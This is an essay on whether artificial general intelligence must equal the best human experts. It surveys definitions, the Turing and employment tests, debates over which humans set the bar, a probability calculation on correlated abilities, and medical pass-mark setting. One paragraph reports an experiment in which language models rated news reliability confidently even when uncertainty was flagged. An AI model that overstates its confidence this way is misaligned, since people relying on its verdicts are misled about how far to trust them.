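# Must artificial general intelligence match the greatest human experts?

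## What is being asked, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is artificial intelligence with broad, human-level cognitive ability. It is often defined more specifically as AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. But "a human" could mean a typical person, an ordinary expert, or the best person at each task. An ordinary expert is a qualified and competent practitioner of a field who is not among its best. If "a human" means the best person at each task, an AGI has to equal the top experts, who are the few best people in each field, living or dead.

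These readings set very different standards. A typical adult would not know how to begin proving a new theorem. An ordinary professional mathematician proves new results that a few dozen colleagues read. Emmy Noether and Srinivasa Ramanujan changed what other mathematicians worked on. A machine at any of these levels does mathematics "as well as a human", so two people can use that phrase while picturing machines of very different ability.

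In 2026 AI systems proved famous open conjectures, so some of their work surpasses that of almost every living mathematician. Their abilities are still uneven, so whether the same system counts as AGI can now depend on which human it is compared with.

Definitions of AGI in the research literature do not settle whether it must match the greatest human experts. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions of AGI and related ideas. One of them, credited to the AI researchers Shane Legg (a co-author of the paper) and Ben Goertzel, describes a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The paper points out that this leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?" *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, concluding that people differ so much in culture, upbringing, schooling and access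 to tools that "human-level" cannot define anything. That may be right as a point about formal theory, but a judge can still choose a reference human, meaning the person or group whose performance serves as the bar, and say openly which one it is.

### The terms

Breadth is the range of cognitive tasks that a person or system can do. A parent who explains fractions, reads a tenancy agreement, plans a train journey and settles a quarrel between two children in one evening has breadth, but may do none of these things especially well. Depth is how well a person or system does one kind of task. A piano tuner who hears a fault in a string that sounds fine to everyone else has depth. Morris and colleagues call breadth "generality" and depth "performance".

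An AGI needs breadth by definition. The everyday picture is a capable new colleague who can draft a letter, check a budget and learn an unfamiliar booking system by the end of the week. How much depth an AGI needs is disputed, and a system can have breadth without depth. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, as the journalist George Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, whereas the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general.

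Originality means producing ideas that are both new and valuable. These range from a dish that a cook improvises and the neighbours copy to a new theory of gravity. A random string of words is new but worthless, so it isn't original. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) cite nearly the same two criteria, novelty and high quality, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI with human cognitive abilities. They warn that quality is subjective and varies by field, especially when a work has entirely new features. They therefore don't include creativity as one of their ten faculties, and propose testing abilities that underlie it, such as switching between ways of thinking.

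A jagged profile is an uneven set of abilities, far above humans in some tasks and below most humans in others. A person who can name the weekday of any date in history but can't find the way home from the station has a similar profile. Most people are uneven to a lesser degree. The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) writes in *What is AGI?* that any given person does most things badly or passably and stands out in only a handful.

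Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) observe in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that people's skill in one field is somewhat correlated with their skill in others. An examiner can therefore infer quite a lot about a person from a small sample of their skills. The same inference fails for a machine like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, because it could not apply its skill to any other kind of problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it.

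### Three questions that run together

Someone might object that an AI is not generally intelligent until it has made a discovery like Einstein's. The objection could be about what general intelligence is, if the speaker thinks it requires great originality. It could be about evidence, if the speaker thinks general intelligence requires less than that but would need to see a great discovery to be convinced that the machine has it and is not just reciting. Or it could be about consequences, if the speaker thinks only an AI that makes such discoveries would change the world enough to deserve the name. A reply to one of these claims may not answer the others.

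MIRI describes general intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means roughly getting good results on many kinds of problem without unlimited resources. This description doesn't mention a human level. *General intelligence*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people tend to equate such wide-ranging ability with overall human performance because humans are the only species known to have it, although a mind of very different design might have one without the other. Generality also comes in degrees, according to *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI risk. Humans themselves fall short of the maximum, since no unaided person can learn to play chess as well as the best programs do. How much breadth counts as "general" is therefore partly a choice.

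A test provides only evidence of the thing it tests for, and that evidence can mislead. MIRI recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Chess programs went on to beat every human player but could do nothing else. This history is a reason to doubt that any single deep achievement, including a mathematical proof, shows general intelligence. The parallel is imperfect, though, because a language model that proves theorems can also do many other things.

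*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes human-level capability from transformative impact. It credits the analyst Holden Karnofsky with an early statement of a transformative threshold, a process that automates scientific and technological advancement. A system that did this and little else could transform the economy without being general. Morris and colleagues argue that AGI should be defined by what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Under that definition, a system might qualify as AGI but have little effect because law or caution keeps it out of use.

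Treating these questions as one can make a disagreement about definitions look like a disagreement about capabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences of definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds the same thing in the 2023 dispute over a research team's report of "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. More demonstrations will not settle such a dispute, and it has continued into 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does, and OpenAI suggested in September that AGI may have arrived.

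### Where earlier writers put the bar

The British mathematician Alan Turing declined to define thinking. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. He forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes, so a machine could meet the forecast by fooling its questioner three times in ten.

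Turing's sample answers show that he imagined an ordinary respondent. It declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, saying it could never write poetry. When asked to add 34957 and 70764, it waits about half a minute and replies 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing also treated success in the game as sufficient for thinking, but not necessary. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so unlike human thinking that the machine would fail the game. He called this objection "a very strong one" but set it aside because the objection would not matter if a machine did succeed.

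Machines have since passed the test. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, which Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* summarises, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute text conversations. Few people think this settles the question of AGI. Morris and colleagues had already concluded that the test is insufficient, because in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool.

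The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a paper about arms races, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation, such as managing a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. He does not say how well the machine must plan the battle, only that it must be usable where a person would otherwise be needed. He also does not think it needs genius to upset the balance of power. He thinks a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, because it would not tire and its owners could copy it without twenty years of schooling for each copy.

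Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's phrase, and Legg arrived at it independently. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects in "2002 or so" and needed a title. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because narrow AI is also real in its own sense (*Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, MIRI, 2013). He emailed friends for ideas, and Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues date the coinage to 2001 and the book to 2007; Goertzel remembers the book coming out in 2005.) The editors also disliked the rival term "strong AI". Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed wrong for a chess player as good as Deep Blue, and the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether computers have minds.

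So the new name distinguished AGI from narrow systems, however brilliant those were. The book's description of AGI, which Burnell and colleagues quote, requires a system to have some self-understanding and self-control, to solve many kinds of complex problems in many settings, and to learn to solve problems it had no information about when it was built. The description doesn't mention human beings, whether typical or exceptional. Goertzel later gave a formal definition of generality that separates it from degree of intelligence.

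In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a leading figure in early AI research, again proposed comparing machines with humans, this time by the jobs they can do. His "employment test", which the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes at length, requires AI programs to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and it measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform "acceptably". Nilsson took a sample of 22 occupations from an American job listing. The sample includes receptionist, dishwasher, paralegal, proofreader, geographer and marriage counsellor, but no physicist, mathematician or composer. By MIRI's account, he then relaxed the test so that a job counts if machines could do it, whether or not anyone automates it. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson's 2008 lecture slides, puts his test beside Turing's under the heading "How would we know?", which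 makes it a proposal about what would count as evidence of human-level AI.

"Acceptably" is an employer's standard, so the required depth is roughly that of an ordinary worker in each trade. But MIRI doubts that any single human could pass vocational exams for a long list of such jobs, so the employment test demands more breadth than any one person has ever managed. A more recent proposal, *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, keeps Nilsson's idea and specifies the depth. A judge designs several days of computer-based work, including training, and the machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

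Writers on AGI were still vague about the required depth of ability well into the 2010s. Adams and colleagues complained that narrow systems lacked the common sense of a typical five-year-old, "let alone a fully educated adult professional". Those are very different standards, but there was little reason to choose between them while no machine came near either. This history is weak evidence in the present dispute. No early author required an AGI to equal the greatest experts, but most did not rule out that requirement either. When they gave examples, they tended to pick ordinary people doing ordinary work.

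The term has since come to imply greater ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost all cognitive tasks. Goertzel expected machines to pass the human level sooner or later and called that level "an arbitrary point".

### What a judge has to decide

An arbitrary point still has to go somewhere if anyone is to use it. A person who sets the bar, or who judges whether a system has cleared it, faces these decisions:

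1. Which humans are the comparison: typical people, ordinary experts, or the best person at each task?
2. How deep is deep enough? Medicine, law and other professions already set pass marks for human candidates, and a judge can borrow their methods or find reasons not to.
3. How much error is forgivable? People make mistakes too, but thousands of copies of one system may all make the same mistake on the same case.
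4. Does general intelligence require originality, and if so, how much of it do most people have?
5. Could a controlled experiment show originality? One candidate is to train an AI only on what was known before a great discovery and see whether it makes the discovery.
6. How much credit does a machine earn for a new mathematical result, given the ideas and the guidance that people supplied?
7. How should superb results in some tasks and poor ones in others combine into one verdict, or should there be one verdict at all?
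8. What is the verdict for? A hospital choosing a triage assistant and a government preparing for automated science may need different bars.

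## Which humans should the machine be compared with?

Current definitions of AGI compare the machine with human standards ranging from a typical adult to the whole species at its best. Much of this variation exists because people define the term for different purposes.

### From typical people to the whole human range

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets the lowest bar. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, he uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Such an agent would have to follow the plot of a film but not prove a new theorem. In 2023, Legg complained that some people now wanted a bar so high that most humans would fail it.

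Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare the machine with a well-educated adult. They wanted a numerical measure, so they score the machine on abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from the results of mental tests. Goertzel's older "robot college student test", which MIRI quotes, sets a similar standard. It requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes in the same way as the human students and get its degree. A new graduate knows more than a typical adult but usually can't do the work of a surgeon or a tax lawyer.

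Morris and colleagues don't choose a single bar. Their Levels of AGI grade a system by how it compares with skilled adults:

| Level | Performance | A narrow system they put there in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None, because the system uses no AI | Calculator software |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
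| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional (once called "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

Each level also has a general version, for systems that reach it on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high and below 100%, because individual people are also better at some tasks than others. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI" and no system higher, a rating that is now badly out of date.

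The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. A machine's English prose is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, and by the same rule its organic chemistry is compared with that of chemists. This makes "Competent AGI" more demanding than it sounds. Morris and colleagues say it best matches several older definitions, including Legg's, but Legg's definition covers only tasks that people can typically do. "Competent AGI" covers most cognitive tasks, and on a specialist task the median skilled adult is an ordinary expert.

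OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Those humans are presumably the people who now do that work for pay. Morris and colleagues place this definition at the Exceptional level, though the charter doesn't specify whether the machine has to beat the average accountant or nearly all accountants. They like that economic value offers a possible yardstick, but object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price.

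The most demanding standard compares the machine with the full range of human abilities. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, defines AGI in an interview in Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis* as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. Legg calls this level "full AGI" and includes in it exceptional achievements such as developing new scientific theories or composing symphonies. Both men place superintelligence above this level. Hassabis's examples, in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, are a mind that could think in 14 dimensions or take in data from weather satellites as part of itself.

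### The argument against a bar that humans fail

Chen and colleagues, whose comment appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, argue for a bar well below Einstein. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A system has general intelligence if its cognitive abilities are broad enough and deep enough. Clear cases fix what "enough" means.
2. Individual human beings are clear cases. A pocket calculator clearly lacks general intelligence, however good it is at sums.
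3. So a requirement that essentially all humans fail cannot be a requirement for general intelligence. Nobody expects a physicist to match Einstein, and nobody thinks the physicist lacks general intelligence as a result. General intelligence therefore does not require perfection.
4. People judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They should judge machines in the same way.
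5. Today's best language models do as much as people demand of one another, and more. So they have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues concede that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They instead offer three levels of evidence, summarised by Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego. The first, the Turing-test level, consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, the expert level, includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, the superhuman level, means revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues held that frontier models had reached the first two levels and did not need to reach the third, because so few humans do. AI systems have since proved famous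 conjectures, so they may now have reached the third level in mathematics, but the argument does not depend on that.

Step 3 is sound. If people have general intelligence but fail some condition, then general intelligence does not require that condition. The forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* makes the same point more bluntly. It also accuses the other side of a trick, presenting AGI as a human-level milestone and then declaring it distant because machines miss a standard that almost no human meets.

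However, step 3 rules out the expert level as well as the third, because hardly anyone has an olympiad gold medal and even fewer people can solve PhD-level problems in several fields. The only requirements left are literacy and adequate conversation. Chen and colleagues can accept this, since they regard the expert evidence as more than anyone asks of a person. But their positive case then rests on step 4, because a bar that low is convincing only if conversation is as good a sign of wide ability in a machine as in a human.

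The argument is also about general intelligence, which may not mean quite the same thing as "AGI". *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the comment, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from one term to the other, although many people use "AGI" interchangeably with "superintelligence". Someone who uses "AGI" for a technological milestone can agree that every physicist has general intelligence and still reserve "AGI" for a machine that does what only the best physicists have done.

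### Should the species set the bar?

Hassabis uses the word in roughly that way. At a Google event in May 2025, he said that people were conflating what a typical individual can do with what the human brain can do "as an architecture". He would use "AGI" for the latter, which he called "a more theoretical construct". Sandbox Labs AI's *Beyond Language Models* (2025) and VentureBeat's *At Google I/O, Sergey Brin makes surprise appearance* both report these remarks.

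His reason is that the brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible. All human brains share roughly one design, so whatever one of them has achieved shows what the design can achieve. The achievements of Einstein and Mozart therefore count as part of what general intelligence is, and a machine that cannot do such things lacks something the human design has. Most people never compose a symphony, but that doesn't undermine the argument, because most never had the training, the time or the wish to, and their brains may have been capable of it.

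This partly answers step 3. The physicist who falls short of Einstein has the same general kind of brain, and Hassabis's standard applies to the kind of brain rather than to the individual. But the reasoning has a gap, because the human design has never produced an Einstein and a Mozart in one person. If the machine has to do everything that any human has ever done, it must meet a standard that Einstein would fail on music and Mozart on physics. It would be fairer to compare designs, by considering whether one machine design, given different training, could yield a great physicist in one copy and a great composer in another. It is also uncertain whether a typical brain could have become Einstein's under any upbringing. If it could not, "the human architecture" is already an average over rather different machines.

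Hassabis sometimes describes generality in a way that fits this fairer reading. He told an interviewer for CMSWire that "when we say general, we mean general learning", and that the test is whether a system can learn new knowledge in any domain. On that view, a machine must be able to become a great composer but need not be one already, and current models' lack of lasting learning would count against them more than their failure to compose a great symphony.

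Hassabis also has an example that suggests comparing AGI with an individual. In a June 2026 conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published, he recalled watching Deep Blue play Kasparov and being more impressed by Kasparov, who held his own against the computer and could also speak five languages, do politics and drive a car. Hassabis was impressed that a single mind could have such breadth as well as great depth in one field. Kasparov is one of the greatest chess players who ever lived, but he is a much easier standard to meet than all of humanity's best work put together.

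### Are humans general at all?

Both sides so far treat human beings as the model of general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and seeing, and that people feel their intelligence is general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

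Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is the chess player Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest of all time. Programs that play far better than Carlsen are no longer hard to write, so the researchers conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, and that humans in general are bad at it. They make the same point about echolocation, which some animals use to navigate and people can't do at a high level.

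When LeCun's side made this argument in 2025, Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. They said the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time, memory or attention, and that under real limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

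The answer is right about the limits, but it may not matter much for choosing a bar. If "general" means able to do any computable task within a human lifetime, no one is general and the word is useless for comparing minds. Most writers on AGI use the word more loosely, to mean able to handle a wide range of the tasks people care about. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that humans have general intelligence and set the contrary view aside as too disconnected from most AI discourse. In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls this assumption the important step and doubts that Turing would have made it. Easwaran points out that Turing had a precise idea of universality for computation, but says it isn't clear that he would have applied it to intelligence, where speed presumably matters.

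The chess example weakens the case for the high bar more than the case for the low one. Hassabis treats the peak of human achievement as a natural standard, the limit of what general intelligence has so far been shown to do. In chess, the human peak was just another level that programs passed on their way to much stronger play. A typical adult is an arbitrary standard too, but employers and patients can at least use it to judge what to expect from a machine.

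Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do useful things that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. This definition no longer uses humans as the model for AI, but it still uses human performance as a threshold, so it leaves open which humans a system must exceed. Exceeding humans at radiology, for example, could mean outperforming the median radiologist or every radiologist.

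### Did Legg lower the goalposts?

The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks the bar was lowered recently. In 2023 Legg wrote that by AGI he meant "better than typical human performance" on virtually all the cognitive tasks that humans can typically do. Marcus replied in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that this subtle redefinition moved the goalposts dramatically. About eighteen months earlier, Marcus had defined AGI as a flexible, general intelligence at least roughly as resourceful and reliable as "human intelligence", and he says nobody, including Legg, objected.

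Marcus also points to a bet he had offered Musk, which listed five tasks: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Ordinary untrained people can do the first three but not the last two. Marcus argues that since the field generally thought these criteria reasonable, everyone at the time took for granted that AGI meant more than beating ordinary people.

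The historical case that the requirement has been lowered is weak. Legg's wording in 2023 is close to the definition from the 2000s that Morris and colleagues credit to him and Goertzel. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a 2026 reply to Chen and colleagues, go back instead to a formal definition that Legg published with Marcus Hutter in 2007. It describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. That definition is broader than one based on typical people, but it treats intelligence as a matter of degree and sets no minimum, so it can't be used to show that anyone has since lowered the requirement.

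Marcus's argument about reliability is stronger. He notes that people are bad at long multiplication, but no one would buy a calculator advertised as better than the average human. If people will use AGI as a tool, human error rates may be too high. This is a reason to require fewer mistakes, but a machine could meet that requirement without matching any of the greatest human experts. Marcus himself defines AGI by reference to "human intelligence" without specifying whose.

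Legg's two terms, minimal and full AGI, partly resolve this dispute, because someone who thinks typical human performance is too low a standard can say "full AGI" and be understood. They leave open which of the two should be called simply "AGI".

### Can performance settle the matter?

Some critics reject step 4, the inference from behaviour. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) compares Chen and colleagues to a miner who defines gold as "a yellow metal" and announces that the evidence of gold is clear. That definition is too loose to distinguish gold from pyrite, a mineral that only looks like it. Feser says that defining intelligence by the tasks performed likewise fails to distinguish real intelligence from a simulation. He thinks intelligence is essentially the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason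 from one proposition to another. He argues that computers only imitate this, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. He likens AI to stage magic, in which better tricks make the show more convincing but can never produce real magic.

The conjuring analogy fits some tasks better than others. A conjuror only seems to saw a person in half, but a valid proof is still valid when a machine finds it. Feser can reply that the machine doesn't understand the proof. No test of performance could confirm or refute that claim about minds. It also has no bearing on how skilled the machine must be, because if imitation is the problem, the machine would fail whether it perfectly imitated Einstein or a bus driver.

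Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that intelligent behaviour in people has no rival explanation, whereas in a language model it has one, the known mechanism of predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci would accept AGI only if that mechanism could not fully account for the behaviour. But if neuroscience one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons, the same reasoning would seem to imply that people are not intelligent, unless humans are exempt because the concept of intelligence began with them.

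The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, makes a stronger version of this argument. An enormous look-up table with a stored reply to every possible question could in principle pass any typed test without being at all intelligent. Output alone therefore never proves intelligence, and a careful judge also uses everything else known about the source. Maudlin suggests that a shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but shouldn't trust that glance in a town full of people who make imitation fruit. On this view, treating the same answers differently when they come from a machine is sound reasoning rather than bias.

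Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why the source matters. Researchers asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news outlets under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, so a judge who saw only those would have missed a difference in how people and models handled uncertainty. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a verdict, while the models tended to answer confidently even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input.

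The sensible response to Maudlin's point is to test a machine more widely than one would test a person, and on unfamiliar cases. Comparing the machine with a genius instead of a typical adult would not help, because one brilliant result is even weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's.

### Ten abilities at once

*Turing cycles* calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities" and says both yes and no to whether AI has it. Anyone who wants a single answer has to decide how many of those abilities must meet the human standard, which can matter as much as which humans set it.

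If ten abilities were unrelated, the chance of a person being above the median in all of them would be the same as the chance of getting ten heads in ten coin tosses, or 1 in 1,024. But human abilities are related. Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If scores follow the normal bell curve and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, a figure chosen for illustration and not measured, then 1 person in 11 is above the median in all ten.

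The proof uses eleven independent numbers, Z₀ to Z₁₀, drawn from the same standard normal distribution. A person's score on ability *i* is Zᵢ − Z₀. Each score has variance 2 and each pair of scores has covariance 1, because they share Z₀, so the correlation is ½ as required. The median score is zero, so a person is above the median in all ten abilities exactly when Z₀ is the smallest of the eleven numbers. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1 in 11.

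A similar calculation works for the top 1%. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the top 1% begins at 2.326 × √2, or about 3.29. Write *g* for −Z₀, the part that lifts or lowers all ten scores together. For a person with a given *g*, the chance of clearing the bar in any one ability is Φ(*g* − 3.29), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Once *g* is fixed the ten abilities are independent, so the chance of clearing all ten is that number to the tenth power. Averaging over people, with φ as the normal density, gives

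P = ∫ φ(*g*) Φ(*g* − 3.29)¹⁰ d*g* ≈ 9.45 × 10⁻⁶

or about 1 in 106,000. The same method gives the figure for the top 10%:

| Bar in all ten abilities | If abilities were unrelated | If every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| Top 10% | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 620 |
| Top 1% | 1 in 10²⁰ | about 1 in 106,000 |

The number of people in the top 1% in all ten abilities depends heavily on how correlated the abilities are. If they were unrelated, probably nobody who has ever lived would qualify. With a correlation of 0.5, about 75,000 people would qualify in a world of 8 billion. That is still about a thousand times fewer than the 80 million who are in the top 1% for any one ability.

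The effect also applies to the lowest bar. Half of all people are above the median in any one ability, but only 1 in 11 are above it in all ten, and the same proof gives 1 in 101 for a hundred abilities. Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI, as The Decoder describes it, requires a system to pass all the typical human tasks and then withstand months of testing by teams looking for a weak point. Such a team could find a weak point in most people. Chen and colleagues' rule against excluding humans therefore counts against a strict reading of minimal AGI as well as against the Einstein standard.

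If anything, the table's figures overstate how many people would meet the standard in "Levels of AGI". The paper compares the machine with people who have each skill, so a person would have to train for ten professions to be "Competent" in all of them. This is one reason the paper's word "most" matters. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, Z₀ is equally likely to take any place in the order of the eleven numbers, so a person is equally likely to be above the median in any number of abilities from zero to ten. The share of people above the median in at least eight abilities is therefore 3 in 11, three times the share above it in all ten.

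The 1 in 11 people who are above the median in everything are about as rare as those in the top 10% for a single ability. A definition that requires above-median performance in all abilities can therefore be as demanding as one that requires expert performance in one.

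## How professions decide that an expert is good enough

Professions also have to decide when a person is good enough, and hardly any require a newcomer to equal the best. A surgeon can get a licence without being anywhere near the best in the country.

Professions accept practitioners who are not the best mainly because there are too few top experts to meet demand. If only the top 1% of doctors could practise, each would have to see a hundred times as many patients, and most people would never see a doctor. A patient with a chest infection is better off seeing a competent doctor today than waiting two years for a brilliant one. Much professional work is also routine, so the best practitioner would often do the same thing as an ordinary one. (Science may be different, if its progress depends on a few outstanding people.) A profession therefore needs a way to tell adequate practitioners from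 inadequate ones. *Standard setting*, a comparison of two ways to set pass marks in medical exams, quotes a definition of this task as "the process of deciding what is good enough".

### How examiners set a pass mark

An exam board could simply fail the bottom fifth of candidates every year. But then a candidate's result would depend on who else sat the exam. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* warns that such rules can pass incompetent candidates and fail competent ones. The usual alternative is the Angoff method, which ties the pass mark to a described level of competence. Examiners use it for Step 1 of the American medical licensing exam and for the tests that Britain's General Medical Council sets for doctors from abroad, according to *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*. It works like this:

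1. A panel of experts pictures a barely competent candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass.
2. For each question, each judge estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. A judge who finds this hard can imagine 100 such candidates and estimate how many would get it right.
3. The examiners add up each judge's estimates. The total is the score that this judge expects from a barely competent candidate.
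4. They average the totals across the judges, and the average is the pass mark.

Here is an invented example with three judges and five questions:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a heart attack | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Choose an antibiotic for pneumonia | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Interpret a blood gas result | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
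| Work out a drug dose for a child | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Name a rare inherited disorder | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Total | 3.35 | 3.10 | 2.85 | 3.10 |

The pass mark is 3.1 out of 5, or 62%, which would be 124 in an exam with 200 questions like these. A candidate exactly as good as the one the panel pictured would score 124 on average, but luck with particular questions would typically move the score by about six in either direction, assuming the answers are independent. Such a candidate would pass only about half the time. With any pass mark, therefore, some competent people will fail and some incompetent people will pass, which are the two errors that *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* describes.

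The choice of judges matters even more than luck in this example. Judge A alone would have set the mark at 134 and Judge C at 114. Real judges also picture the borderline candidate differently, and specialists on a panel may not know what a generalist at that stage should know. Many versions of the method therefore let judges see one another's estimates and revise them. *Insights into the Angoff method* cites a study in which discussion brought the judges' estimates closer together but no closer to how candidates actually performed. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* says these probabilities are practically impossible to estimate and concludes that setting a pass mark is a matter of policy, not a mathematical technique.

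Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Standard setting anchor statements*, object to the principle itself because they think judges should consider how important it is to know the answer, not how hard the question is. In the example, the panel expects a barely competent doctor to get the child's dose wrong about a third of the time. Because only the total score counts, a candidate can miss that question and still pass.

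Despite these weaknesses, an inexact pass mark can still be useful. The Angoff method requires a panel to describe a candidate who would barely pass, and other people can then dispute that description. Definitions of AGI rarely include such a description. Someone who wants an AGI to perform "at expert level" could at least say whether they mean an expert who would barely pass, a typical one or an outstanding one.

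### The ordinary skilled practitioner in law

English law reached a similar standard through a lawsuit. In 1954 John Bolam, a patient at Friern Hospital in London, broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy. The doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant or restrained him. Bolam sued over both omissions and over the failure to warn him of the risk. According to MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*, expert witnesses at the 1957 trial testified that a significant body of medical opinion opposed relaxants and restraints, and that restraints could make a fracture more likely. The jury found for the hospital.

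Courts usually judge negligence by what "the man on the top of a Clapham omnibus" would do, an old lawyers' phrase for an ordinary member of the public. That man has no medical skill, so Mr Justice McNair told the jury to compare the doctor with an "ordinary skilled man" who practises the same specialty. Courts compare an obstetrician, for example, with an ordinary obstetrician. McNair added that a man "need not possess the highest expert skill" to avoid being negligent.

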